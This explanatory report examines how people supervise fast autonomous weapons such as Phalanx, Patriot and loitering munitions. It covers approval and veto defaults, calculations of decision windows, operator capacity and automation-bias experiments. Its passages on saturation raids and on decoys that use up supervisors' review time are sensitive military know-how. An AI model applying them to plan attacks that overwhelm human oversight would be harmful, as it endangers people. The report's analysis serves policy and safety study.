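# Human supervision of fast autonomous weapon decisions in contested environments

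## What autonomous weapons decide and what a supervisor does

An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Land mines are an old, crude example, since they go off when someone steps on them and nobody chooses the victim. In 1980 the US Navy began to fit its ships with Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can shoot down incoming missiles by itself. Since then armed forces have added similar functions to missile batteries, armoured vehicles and drones. Human supervisors watch such weapons and approve or stop their attacks. This is difficult because an attack may take only seconds, and an enemy will often be trying to blind, deceive or overwhelm the weapon and its crew at the same time. Some states and humanitarian organisations want a treaty that guarantees human control. Others hold that the existing law of war is enough, or that waiting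 for a person to decide leads to deaths.

### One engagement, step by step

On 30 January 2024 a cruise missile fired by the Houthis, an Iran-backed armed movement in Yemen, came within about a mile of the US destroyer *Gravely* in the Red Sea before the ship's Phalanx shot it down. Lendon's CNN report from that week, *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*, quotes Carl Schuster, a former Navy captain, who estimated that the missile was flying at about 600 miles an hour and was some four seconds from the hull when a burst of two to three seconds destroyed it. His estimate is consistent with the reported distance, since a missile at that speed covers a mile in six seconds and the burst takes at least two of them. US warships had stopped dozens of earlier attacks much farther out. The official who confirmed the incident for Navy Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical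 mile of USS Gravely* (2024) would not explain why the Phalanx, the ship's last line of defence, had to stop this one.

An engagement is one use of force against one target, from detection to impact. NavWeaps, a specialist site on naval weapons, sets out how Phalanx carries one through:

1. Detect: a search radar turning 90 times a minute picks up an object at about ten nautical miles.
2. Track: software follows the object's course and speed.
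3. Identify: the software checks whether the object is coming closer, whether it could hit the ship, and whether its speed lies between a set minimum and maximum.
4. Decide: the software ranks the threats, up to six at a time, and a second radar locks on to the most urgent at about five miles.
5. Fire: the gun opens up at about two miles. The radar follows the outgoing rounds as well as the missile, and the mount shifts until the stream of rounds meets the target.
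6. Assess: the software counts the target as dead if it vanishes from the radar, or if its speed and direction change abruptly as it breaks up. The gun then turns to the next threat or stops.

A machine can perform all six steps. The US Navy's *MK 15* (2021), the official fact file on the Phalanx gun, lists the whole sequence from search to kill assessment among the gun's automatic functions. But the machine does less at each step than the verbs suggest. Phalanx identifies targets by their movement and cannot read the friend-or-foe signals that friendly aircraft transmit, so a friendly jet on the wrong course at the wrong speed would meet the same criteria as a missile. Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that such systems execute processes and make no decisions in any real sense. The word "decide" can still be used if it means only that the program's output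 determines whether the gun fires.

### In, on and out of the loop

The crew's role depends on whether the gun is switched to manual or automatic mode. In manual mode, the gun runs the sequence up to a recommendation to fire, and an operator pulls the trigger. In automatic mode, the program runs the whole sequence, including firing, while the operator watches from the ship's combat information centre. Lendon does not report which mode the *Gravely*'s crew had chosen.

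The usual terms for such arrangements describe the human's position relative to a loop. A person *in the loop* must approve each attack. A person *on the loop* watches and can stop attacks. When people are *out of the loop*, nobody can intervene after activation. Phalanx belongs in the first category in manual mode and, on most accounts, in the second in automatic mode. Britain's Brimstone missile can belong in the third because, after launch, it can search an assigned area for armoured vehicles without further instructions.

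The labels describe the person's position, but it is often more useful to know what happens if that person does nothing. Under an *approval default*, the weapon fires only if a person says yes. Under a *veto default*, it fires unless a person says no in time. The two therefore produce opposite results when a supervisor is distracted, undecided or cut off from the weapon. On the *Gravely*, if the supervisor had done nothing, an approval default would have let the missile through, while a veto default would have saved the ship. Had the radar track been a friendly aircraft, the veto default would have fired on it and the approval default would have spared it.

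People who use the loop labels sometimes overlook this difference. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes a "human-in-the-loop" mode on some Israeli loitering munitions, which are weapons that circle over an area until they find something to strike. In that mode the operator supervises and can abort the attack until a few seconds before impact, which is a veto despite the mode's name. SIPRI also assumes that close-in guns such as Phalanx normally run with a human on the loop. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on lethal autonomous weapons, puts Phalanx out of the loop because a person may be able to switch the gun off but cannot monitor and react at anything like its speed. Both classifications are defensible, but the labels alone don't show that they describe the same gun.

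Whether an operator is in or on the loop can depend on orders rather than hardware. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril. Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, operators in the field must approve each attack. A change of orders could remove that requirement without any change to the drone. Official definitions mostly depend on whether the weapon can select and engage targets by itself, as in the characterisation that states have been negotiating under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) points out that US policy, in Directive 3000.09, does not require a human in the loop.

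### When a decision becomes a confirmation

A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions and leaves the decision to a person. It differs from an autonomous weapon in law and in design because a person must act on the recommendation before the weapon fires. Iron Dome, the Israeli defence against rockets, includes software that calculates where a rocket will land and may suggest letting it fall if nothing of value is there. Decision-support software can also be used away from any weapon. Just Security notes that in the war in Iran, AI already automated or advised on steps before and after aiming and firing, which definitions centred on the weapon tend to miss.

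In a fast engagement, the operator's decision can be hard to distinguish from the software's. When Phalanx is in manual mode, the software picks the track, tests it, ranks it and recommends firing. The operator has no time to look for other evidence and sees the situation largely through the same radar data. The risk that refusing a correct recommendation will sink the ship is easier to see on a console than the risk that accepting a wrong one will kill someone outside it. Most operators will fire, and they will usually be right to. The operator still formally makes the decision and remains in the chain of legal responsibility, but may add almost nothing to the software's output except delay. The pace alone can cause this problem, even with a sceptical operator. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or to miss what the machine misses, makes it worse.

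Wood argues that pressing a button to release a weapon is not meaningful control if the person does not understand the machine and the situation. A supervisor with a veto and a full minute to study a track may exercise more judgement than one whose approval the weapon requires every two seconds.

Requiring human approval before a weapon fires does not guarantee a good decision either. In June 1996 the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* was practising with its Phalanx gun under manual control against a target towed by a US Navy A-6 aircraft. According to NavWeaps, the radar locked on to the aircraft, the gunnery officer gave the order to fire too early, and the gun shot the A-6 down. Both crew members ejected safely.

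### What effective supervision needs

A supervisor can make a difference during an engagement only if they see the relevant facts, understand them, have time to decide, and have a working means to stop the attack.

A supervisor needs to see more than the weapon's own data. If the gun cannot tell a friendly aircraft from a missile, the supervisor needs that information from another source, such as flight plans or another radar. The supervisor also needs to understand both the situation and the weapon. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship *Missouri* released a cloud of chaff, which is made of radar-reflecting strips, to lure away an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx gun on the nearby frigate *Jarrett*, running in automatic mode, fired at the cloud, and four rounds hit the *Missouri*. Nobody was hurt. A supervisor who saw the chaff on a screen could have prevented this only by knowing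 that the gun might target it.

People can also misread correct information. According to SIPRI, the Aegis combat system on the US cruiser *Vincennes* correctly showed in July 1988 that an Iranian airliner was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. The crew, under stress and expecting an attack, mistook the airliner for a fighter and shot it down.

A supervisor's decision window runs from the moment they can first assess an attack to the last moment they can stop it. It starts after detection, because a person can learn little from a dot at ten miles, and ends before impact, because nobody can recall a fired round. The supervisor also needs a stop control that is within reach and acts on the weapon before the window closes. On a ship, this may be a switch on a console. For a distant drone, it may depend on a radio link.

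US Directive 3000.09, as Wood quotes it, addresses some of this by requiring autonomous weapons to be understandable to trained operators, to give transparent feedback on their status, and to come with clear procedures for switching them on and off. Good design can meet those requirements, but it cannot do much about the time a supervisor has, which depends mainly on how fast the threat is and how far away it is when someone detects it.

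Wood argues that a commander can control a weapon without watching it operate, just as a person who sets a thermostat controls the temperature without watching the boiler. The commander does this through mission limits, which are fixed before launch and restrict the target type, area, duration and number of attacks. This is a serious alternative to supervision, but it is a different activity, because the limits reflect what the commander knew at launch, while a supervisor is there to respond to what happens afterwards.

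### The main classes in use

At least 89 countries had automatic air defences in 2017, according to SIPRI. The other classes were rarer then, though drones have multiplied since.

| Class | What it attacks | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Close-in guns (Phalanx, Goalkeeper) | Missiles and aircraft about to hit a ship or base | Switch the gun on, watch, stop it if necessary |
| Missile defence (Patriot, Iron Dome, Aegis) | Missiles, rockets or aircraft over a wider area | Approve launches or supervise an automatic mode, depending on the threat |
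| Vehicle protection (Trophy, Arena) | Rockets and anti-tank missiles heading for the vehicle | Switch the system on or off |
| Loitering munitions (Harpy, Harop) | Radars, vehicles and other targets in a set area | Set the area and target type; with some models, also approve or abort |
| Drones with autonomous final guidance (Switchblade 600) | A target that an operator has picked | Choose the target; the drone can finish the attack alone |

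Vehicle protection systems leave a supervisor the least time to intervene. SIPRI cites a calculation that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the launcher is at least 400 metres away. To stop one fired from ten metres, it must react within half a millisecond. No person can intervene that quickly, so the crew's only real decision is whether to have the system on when friendly troops and civilians are nearby.

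Loitering munitions may stay in the air for hours, but they search for targets away from the people who launched them. The Harpy, which Israel developed to destroy air-defence radars, detects a radar signal and attacks its source with no human involvement after launch. In drones with final guidance, a person chooses the target and the software only completes the dive. This division of work is changing, however. According to Just Security, the V2U, a Russian drone used against Ukraine, can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator.

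Buyers of sentry guns, a small class of weapons that guard borders and bases, do not always want the autonomy on offer. The South Korean maker DODAAM designed its Super aEgis II to run the whole engagement sequence without a human. Prospective customers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company added modes with a human in or on the loop. In 2015, the company said that every user had chosen to approve each shot.

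### What an enemy changes, and what each side fears

A contested environment is a setting in which an enemy disrupts sensors, communications or the weapon itself. Jamming can blank the supervisor's screen or cut the link to the stop button, and decoys can make a false picture look convincing. A saturation attack, one with more incoming weapons than the defence or its supervisors can handle one by one, leaves less time for each decision. Warships still face attacks of this general kind. *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* (Bahtic, 2026) reports that the US destroyer *Spruance* shot down twelve drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles during its 2026 deployment, though judging by the published totals, not in a single attack. Good performance on a test range may therefore be weak evidence of how well a crew could supervise the weapon in battle. Jamming also gives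 commanders a reason to want more autonomy, because a drone that needs no communications link keeps working when the enemy jams it.

The military case for speed starts from the danger of delay. The Navy built close-in guns for "automated responses that exceed human reaction times", according to *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025). In May 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the US frigate *Stark* while its Phalanx was in standby mode, and 37 sailors died. Even a successful shot can come too late. Schuster warned that if a missile is destroyed within about 200 metres of a ship, large pieces can still pierce the ship's unarmoured parts. On land, Israel reported far fewer losses of armoured vehicles in Gaza in 2014, with Trophy on its tanks, than in Lebanon in 2006, and no civilian casualties from the system. The comparison is loose because the wars were different, but nobody has proposed a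 way for a tank crew to approve each interception.

The humanitarian case for control rests on the limits of the machine's tests. Three questions about movement go a long way towards identifying a missile over open water, but no such test can identify a combatant. SIPRI found that sentry guns recognise people mainly by heat and motion and cannot tell a civilian from a soldier. A person's status can also change with a gesture of surrender. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, accordingly treats Phalanx and Goalkeeper as cases that have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns. PAX is worried about the period after deployment in which a weapon can apply force without anyone's direct approval. A working paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, ICRC (2026), recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting the rest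 to objects that are military by nature. Under that proposal, a gun firing at a cruise missile would remain lawful, but a drone hunting for soldiers in a town would not, however quickly it worked.

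## How many seconds and how many decisions a supervisor has

A supervisor always has less time to decide than a threat takes to arrive after detection. A rough estimate of the decision time requires only a few distances and speeds.

Take the time the threat needs to travel from the point of detection to the closest point at which the defenders can still safely destroy it. Then subtract the time the sensors need to establish a reliable track, the delay on any communications link, and the time the defending weapon needs to reach the meeting point:

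*W* = (*D* − *R*) / *v* − *T* − *C* − *R* / *u*

*D* is the distance from the defender to the threat at detection, and *R* is the distance from the defender to the point where the interceptor meets the threat. The threat flies at speed *v* and the interceptor at speed *u*. *T* is the tracking time, and *C* is the link delay.

### A missile coming over the horizon

A sea-skimming missile stays below a ship's horizon for most of its flight. A radar can first detect it at a distance of about 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height) kilometres, with both heights in metres. The constant accounts for how the atmosphere bends radar waves.

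Suppose the radar stands 20 metres above the water and the missile flies at a height of 5 metres and a speed of 1,000 metres a second, roughly three times the speed of sound. Suppose also that tracking takes 5 seconds, that there is no link delay, and that the ship's interceptors also fly at 1,000 metres a second and must meet the missile 5 kilometres out. All these figures are illustrative. The engagement then runs as follows:

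- 0 seconds: the missile comes over the horizon, 27.6 kilometres away.
- 5 seconds: the ship has a reliable track, and the decision window opens.
- 17.6 seconds: the last useful moment to launch an interceptor, which needs 5 seconds to fly 5 kilometres. The window closes.
- 22.6 seconds: interceptor and missile meet.
- 27.6 seconds: without an interception, the missile hits the ship.

The supervisor has 12.6 of the 27.6 seconds. The assumed speed and height are close to those of real missiles. According to RANE's *United States The Supersonic Anti Ship Missile Threat* (2008), the Russian-made "Sizzler" flies its final stage some 20 feet above the sea and covers the last ten miles in just over 20 seconds. The tracking time is more open to dispute. The National Academies' *Review and Evaluation of the Air Force Hypersonic Technology Program* (1998) gave a hypothetical air-defence system a reaction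 time of 8 seconds, and Boord and Hoffman's textbook treatment, *Missile Defense Problem*, uses 10 in an example. Boord and Hoffman measure reaction time from detection to launch, so their figure may already include the operator's decision. If the machinery alone took 8 to 10 seconds, the supervisor would have between 7.6 and 9.6 seconds.

Other changes to the assumptions matter far more, as the table shows. All its figures are illustrative too.

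| Threat or weapon | What differs from the example | Time to impact | Left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket-propelled grenade | Fired at a vehicle from 100 m, at 300 m/s | 0.3 s | Nothing |
| Supersonic missile | Nothing | 28 s | 13 s |
| Supersonic missile, second shot in reserve | First interceptor must meet it 10 km out | 28 s | 3 s |
| Subsonic missile | Flies at 270 m/s | 102 s | 74 s |
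| Supersonic missile, airborne radar | Radar at 3,000 m | 235 s | 220 s |
| Loitering munition over a parked vehicle | Can circle for 5 more minutes; link delay of 1 s each way | Set by the operator | Almost 5 min |

The third row, which allows time for a second shot, is the most awkward for supporters of human approval. To fire again after a miss, the crew must know the result of the first shot within 17.6 seconds of detection. The first interceptor therefore has to meet the missile 10 kilometres out, so it must launch within 7.6 seconds of detection. That leaves the supervisor 2.6 seconds to decide, assuming the crew can recognise a miss instantly. Giving the supervisor ten more seconds would mean giving up the second shot, and many captains would understandably prefer to keep it.

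Earlier detection is the most effective way to lengthen the window. An aircraft's radar can detect the missile more than 200 kilometres away, if it can distinguish the missile from the waves and the aircraft can pass the track to the ship. The window is also longer when the missile is slower. The first five rows of the table cover almost the whole range of human supervision, from no time to several minutes, even though the supervisor is the same in each.

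The third of a second available with the grenade is barely longer than a person needs to press a button when a light comes on, and the vehicle's defences need part of that time. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a commentary from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), accepts that physics sets the time limit here and that a mandatory pause for human review would make no sense. The operator of a loitering munition has far more time and, if the target stays put, can send the munition round again for another look. The link delay counts twice, since the picture reaches the operator late and the command reaches the munition late, but two seconds out of five minutes hardly matters.

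These windows end at the last moment when firing is still useful, which is the correct deadline under an approval default. Under a veto default, the window ends when the software fires. If it fires as soon as it has a track, the supervisor has no time to object, however far away the missile is. Designers can add a pause before firing, but it delays the first shot by its full length.

Crews do not always use the time they have. The first of the two missiles that hit the frigate *Stark* in 1987 took about two minutes to arrive. According to the naval history site Station HYPO, a lookout saw the launch but mistook it for a distant object on the surface. The lookout later reported an incoming missile, but nobody passed the report to the officer who could have acted on it.

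### When the attacks outnumber the reviews

A 12.6-second window gives a supervisor enough time to review one missile carefully. If more missiles arrive per minute than the supervisor can review, some will go unreviewed.

If a review takes 10 seconds, one supervisor can do six a minute. If 20 missiles arrive in a minute, the load is 20 divided by 6, or about 3.3, and the supervisor can review at most 6 of the 20, or 30%. Under an approval default, the other 14 get through unopposed, and under a veto default, the ship fires at 14 objects that nobody has examined.

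Thirty per cent is also the best case, because it assumes that the missiles arrive at convenient intervals, which an attacker will try to avoid. Boord and Hoffman describe a simultaneous raid, in which missiles arrive together from different directions. If all 20 come over the horizon at once, each with a window of 12.6 seconds, the supervisor can fully review only one of them, or 5%, before the windows close. Even if missiles arrived at random and at only three a minute, half the rate the supervisor could handle in theory, more than a quarter would come too soon after another for a full review.

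A saturation attack exploits this limit as well as the limited number of interceptors. A cheap drone or decoy that takes 10 seconds to examine uses as much of the supervisor's time as a real threat, so the attacker doesn't need 20 good missiles. Sending the decoys slightly ahead may help the attacker.

The defender can add supervisors or shorten the reviews. Four people could in principle handle 20 evenly spaced arrivals a minute, if they divided the tracks perfectly and never had to consult each other. A single person would have at most three seconds for each. Most of the available measurements that bear on whether anyone can judge a target that quickly come from studies of driving.

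### How quickly people take over from a machine

In a conditionally automated car, the software drives until it meets a situation it cannot handle, then signals the driver to take over. Takeover time runs from that signal to the driver's first deliberate action, which researchers usually define as turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than a tenth of its travel.

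In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to hand over control and take it back when there was no emergency. The drivers either monitored the system or read a newspaper. Those reading responded more slowly, and their response times varied more. The times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), in which the researchers urge designers to plan for the whole range, not just the average.

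Average takeover times from other experiments look much shorter. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles. It cites an earlier analysis of 520 cases from the literature, in which the mean takeover time was 2.72 seconds, though the means of individual studies ran from 0.69 to 19.79. The mean was 1.14 seconds in 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported from real cars. Typically, most drivers respond fairly quickly and a minority need far more time, so a system designed for the average driver will regularly fail some drivers.

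Touching the brake also doesn't show that a driver has understood the situation. In the experiments that Liang and colleagues compare, researchers recommended giving drivers between 5 and 15 seconds. On average, this consisted of 2.65 seconds for the takeover itself and a 6-second buffer in which to act safely. The total of just under nine seconds suggests that 10 seconds is a reasonable guess for reviewing one target. ARI draws on the same field to propose a minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation and an attack, and it estimates that people need at least roughly three seconds to form even a basic picture of the situation. A supervisor who clears 20 tracks a minute has three seconds for each, which by that standard barely counts as a review.

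ARI calls driving a "close civilian analog" and notes that research on the military case is limited. Both jobs involve long stretches of watching a machine work, followed by a sudden demand to act. But a weapon supervisor at a console in the middle of an attack is already alert and only has to press a button, so the driving figures may overstate how long the supervisor takes to respond.

The driving times probably understate how long a supervisor needs for the judgement itself. A driver sees familiar objects directly and almost never has to ask whether the lorry ahead is really a lorry, but a supervisor has to decide what a symbol on a screen stands for, sometimes without the evidence that would settle the matter. Even drivers take longer to respond when there is more to look at. In one experiment in the review, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and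 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. A mistaken response is also more serious for a supervisor, who may kill the crew of a friendly aircraft, than for a driver who brakes needlessly and usually loses a few seconds. The driving studies are best used to estimate how long it takes to start acting, and the time needed for identification has to be added to that estimate.

### How many robots one person can manage

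Roboticists have studied a related limit under the name "fan-out", the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention. Interaction effort is, roughly, how long it takes to give the robot the attention it needs. Then:

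fan-out = (interaction effort + neglect time) / interaction effort

A robot that needs 10 seconds of attention and can then work alone for 50 has a fan-out of 60 divided by 10, or six. This is the queue calculation with robots in place of missiles. Engineers can raise the fan-out by making the robots more independent or the controls quicker to use.

Olsen and Goodrich list reasons why the formula overestimates how many robots one operator can usefully control. A task may not have enough work for every robot, so if there are two targets, a third robot adds nothing. Robots in a crowded space get in each other's way. The operator also has to remember what each robot was doing, so interaction effort, the formula's main input, rises with the number of robots.

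Waiting causes the largest losses in fan-out, the number of drones one person can control. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, modelled the time that simulated drones spend waiting while the operator reorients, deals with another drone, or fails to notice a problem. Including this time lowered predicted fan-out by up to 67%, which would cut it from six drones to two, mostly because operators lost track of the situation. Fan-out fell by 36% even when the drones ran autonomously and the operator stepped in only for exceptions, which is close to a veto default. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) distinguished how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator believes it can. The two most common fan-out models both overestimated what people achieved, and people fell further below the theoretical maximum when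 their beliefs were less accurate.

Better controls help somewhat. *Body-Motion Control of a Simulated Aerial Swarm from a First-Person View* (2026) describes a September 2026 experiment in which 14 people steered a simulated swarm by moving their bodies and finished 19.4% faster than with a hand-held transmitter. The experiment detected no difference in total workload, though physical effort was greater. If a better interface cut interaction effort by the same share, from 10 seconds to about 8, a fan-out of six would become about seven. That increase would be useful, but a saturation attack would immediately use up the extra capacity.

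Fan-out is also limited because it counts usefully busy robots and does not measure the supervision of force. An armed drone might fly itself for an hour and then find two possible targets within a minute. A favorable average over the hour would not help the person who has to judge both.

### One commander and a hundred vehicles

The most ambitious field test of these limits took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, a US Army base with a mock town for urban training. It was the last exercise in OFFSET, a swarm tactics programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer with a plain yes.

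Two commanders took turns directing the swarm through a virtual-reality headset, from where they could not see the vehicles. On the main days they had between 81 and 93 real drones and ground robots, plus 30 or more simulated ones. Sensors recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and software used these to estimate their workload every five seconds. About 3% of the 12,181 estimates crossed the threshold for overload.

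The commander was overloaded more often than average during busy periods. When official visitors came to watch, the team spent 35 minutes launching as many vehicles as it could and keeping them moving, and the commander was overloaded in 16% of the estimates from that period. The longest unbroken overload came shortly afterwards, while the commander tried to work out which vehicles were still active and which needed new batteries. It lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds, long enough for 17 consecutive decision windows like the one in the missile example.

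The commanders coped because they rarely dealt with individual vehicles. They chose a tactic, such as surveying a building, and software assigned suitable robots to it. In a statement from Oregon State University, Adams compares this to a quarterback picking a play. The commanders lost this advantage when they could not trust the software to choose and had to pick vehicles by hand. One commander felt "red lined". The same commander recalled "flying blind" when position reports were at least half a minute out of date.

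The study should be treated cautiously as evidence about weapons. Both commanders had helped build the system, and other people changed the batteries and monitored safety. The software could not measure the commanders' visual workload, so Adams and colleagues estimated it with a model. Most importantly, the "hostiles" and "non-combatants" in the mock town were printed tags that a camera could read like a barcode, so nobody had to decide whether a person was a fighter. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that less reliable recognition could add to the workload. They showed that one trained person can direct a hundred robots, a considerable result, but they did not test whether that person could judge a hundred attacks. The same caution applies to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), in which another OFFSET team used the exercise to examine whether one operator could command more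 than 150 vehicles.

Sudden changes in the number of drones also make supervision harder. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewer had to report its colour. Adding or removing two drones between clips barely affected accuracy, although after a small reduction people still felt some of the strain of the larger group. Jumps of eight or more drones lowered accuracy, and participants described feeling stressed or panicked. The result is suggestive at best, because the task is far simpler than identifying targets and the samples were small. Still, it suggests that supervisors may perform worse in a saturation attack, when the number of drones jumps suddenly. Hunt and colleagues also argue that there is no universal number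 of drones one person can manage, since it depends on the task, the interface and how the swarm behaves.

### Which engagements leave room for review

Some military writers expect people to end up making almost none of these decisions. The retired US general John Allen and the technology executive Amir Husain call this "hyperwar". According to the American Security Project's *Hyperwar*, they defined it in 2017 as fighting in which people make hardly any decisions in the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The American Security Project expects machines to take over tactical decisions while people keep the strategic ones. In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, Cowen and Williams (2021) write that cycle times "approach zero" with hypersonic weapons, but they still prefer designs that require a person's active consent, except where almost no time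 is left.

Hyperwar describes the tempo of close-range missile defence fairly well, but it is much less convincing as a description of war in general. An attacker does not have to decide within three seconds whether to strike a parked vehicle, and one who strikes it without review has chosen to save time. There can be good reasons for that choice, such as a target that may drive off or a launcher that is about to fire, but they need to be argued case by case.

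A supervisor can realistically review each engagement when the window is well above ten seconds and the targets come one at a time. That covers most attacks by loitering munitions with a working link, strikes on fixed or slow targets, and defence against a lone subsonic missile or a few slow drones. Review is borderline at best against a single supersonic missile, and it requires the crew to give up the second shot.

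When each window is long enough for a decision but there are too many windows, the supervisor can only review targets as a group. The supervisor looks at the raid once and approves fire at everything on a certain bearing above a certain speed. Ten seconds of thought can then cover 20 missiles, much as an OFFSET commander directed dozens of robots with one tactic. But the approval covers every object in the group, including a friendly aircraft that happens to be returning on that bearing. Over open sea, with good information about who is flying, a commander may reasonably accept that risk. In a town, the people in one street may include soldiers, civilians and someone trying to surrender, so the supervisor can learn very little about any one of them by judging the group.

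A person has no time to review the decision to intercept a grenade fired from across the street, or a missile in the last few seconds of its approach. Phalanx locks on at about five miles and opens fire at about two, so a missile travelling at 1,000 metres a second would leave the operator about five seconds in between, too little to work out anything new. People can still decide beforehand whether to switch such a weapon on and where it may fire.

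A ship can face all of these situations in one attack. Its crew may have over a minute to examine the first subsonic missile, then have to judge the next dozen together, and finally have to leave the gun to deal with any that get through.

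## How well people judge machine recommendations under time pressure

Supervisors can misjudge a machine's output even when they have enough time to review it. In March 2003 the crew of a US Patriot missile battery had about a minute to consider an approaching radar track, six times the ten seconds the calculations above allow per target. They mistook it for an enemy missile, fired, and killed two British airmen. A supervisor's value depends on how well they judge the machine's output when they are rushed, bored or short of other evidence.

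### Bias, boredom and lost awareness

Automation bias leads people to make errors of commission, in which they accept a machine's wrong output, and errors of omission, in which they miss what the machine misses. The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. More accurate machines can make automation bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

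A supervisor who doesn't particularly trust the machine can still stop paying attention. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move round a blank clock face for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. Air-defence crews do a similar job for much longer. After Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, the commanding general at Fort Bliss, the US Army's air-defence centre, asked how to get vigilance at the right moment out of "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The question went to John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he concludes that it is unrealistic to expect people who monitor automated systems to stay vigilant for long.

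Even an alert supervisor needs situational awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley's standard definition describes as perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean and projecting what will happen next. A supervisor watching a radar track, for example, might notice that an object is descending through 18,000 feet, realise that it is a friendly jet with a dead transponder, and expect it to turn towards its runway within a minute. People who control a system by hand build up this awareness as they work, but those who only monitor it have to rebuild their awareness when something goes wrong. According to Hawley, they are slower to notice the problem and to act on it, much like the drivers in the takeover experiments.

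Overtrust, inattention and missing information need different remedies. Teaching a crew to be sceptical does little for an operator who has stopped watching the screen, and even a sceptical, alert operator needs other information to check the machine's recommendations against.

### Experiments with wrong advice

In the early 2000s the US Navy was developing a version of its Tomahawk cruise missile that a controller could redirect in flight. A single strike might involve 128 missiles, so the controller would need help choosing which one to send to a new target. Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, tested one form of help on 64 engineering students. After about an hour and a half of training, each student solved two problems on paper, using a grid of missiles, targets and the time left to redirect each missile. In one problem, symbols also ranked the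 three candidate missiles. For half the students this ranking was wrong, because their briefing contained intelligence that the ranking algorithm could not take into account.

The students decided significantly faster with the ranking but were not significantly more accurate overall. Those given a wrong ranking made more mistakes than those given a correct one (p = 0.024). This is weak evidence for automation bias, because each student made only one decision with the aid. The statistical test was also meant for paired answers, but different students received the correct and incorrect rankings. The gain in speed is much clearer (p < 0.001), but it occurred even when the ranking was wrong, so time saved alone would not show whether the aid gave good advice.

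In a later experiment on planning missile strikes, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues found that participants used an automated decision aid significantly more often under time pressure, although their general approach to the problem did not change significantly (*Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*).

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. In most rounds they then received a second opinion, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The opinion was right or wrong at random. After AI advice, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of switching, compared with 25% for people with a moderate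 background and 16% for those with the most. People with some background in AI may therefore be more prone to over-rely on it than people with almost none.

But the curve includes people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one, so not every switch was a mistake. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, barely better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to welcome a second opinion.

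The best military evidence comes from a May 2025 repeat of this experiment, in which Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could check the advice against the picture. Across all trials in these rounds, including those in which the advice was right, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjustment for age, sex, AI background and skill at the task.

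The cadets also paid more attention than the civilians to how trustworthy the adviser was. They switched in 8.5% of cases when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. The civilians switched about equally often either way. This is encouraging, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that it does not prove that military training made the difference. The civilians took part three years earlier and came from nine countries, and fewer than half of the cadets whom the course director invited completed the survey. The cadets were also in no physical danger when they made their decisions.

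Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. That figure is probably too high, because it seems to include many trials in which the advice confirmed an answer that was already right and the cadet had nothing to change. The cadets' total of 516 trials is close to the 524 that the design would produce with no exclusions (236 cadets, five easier rounds, AI advice in four out of nine cases).

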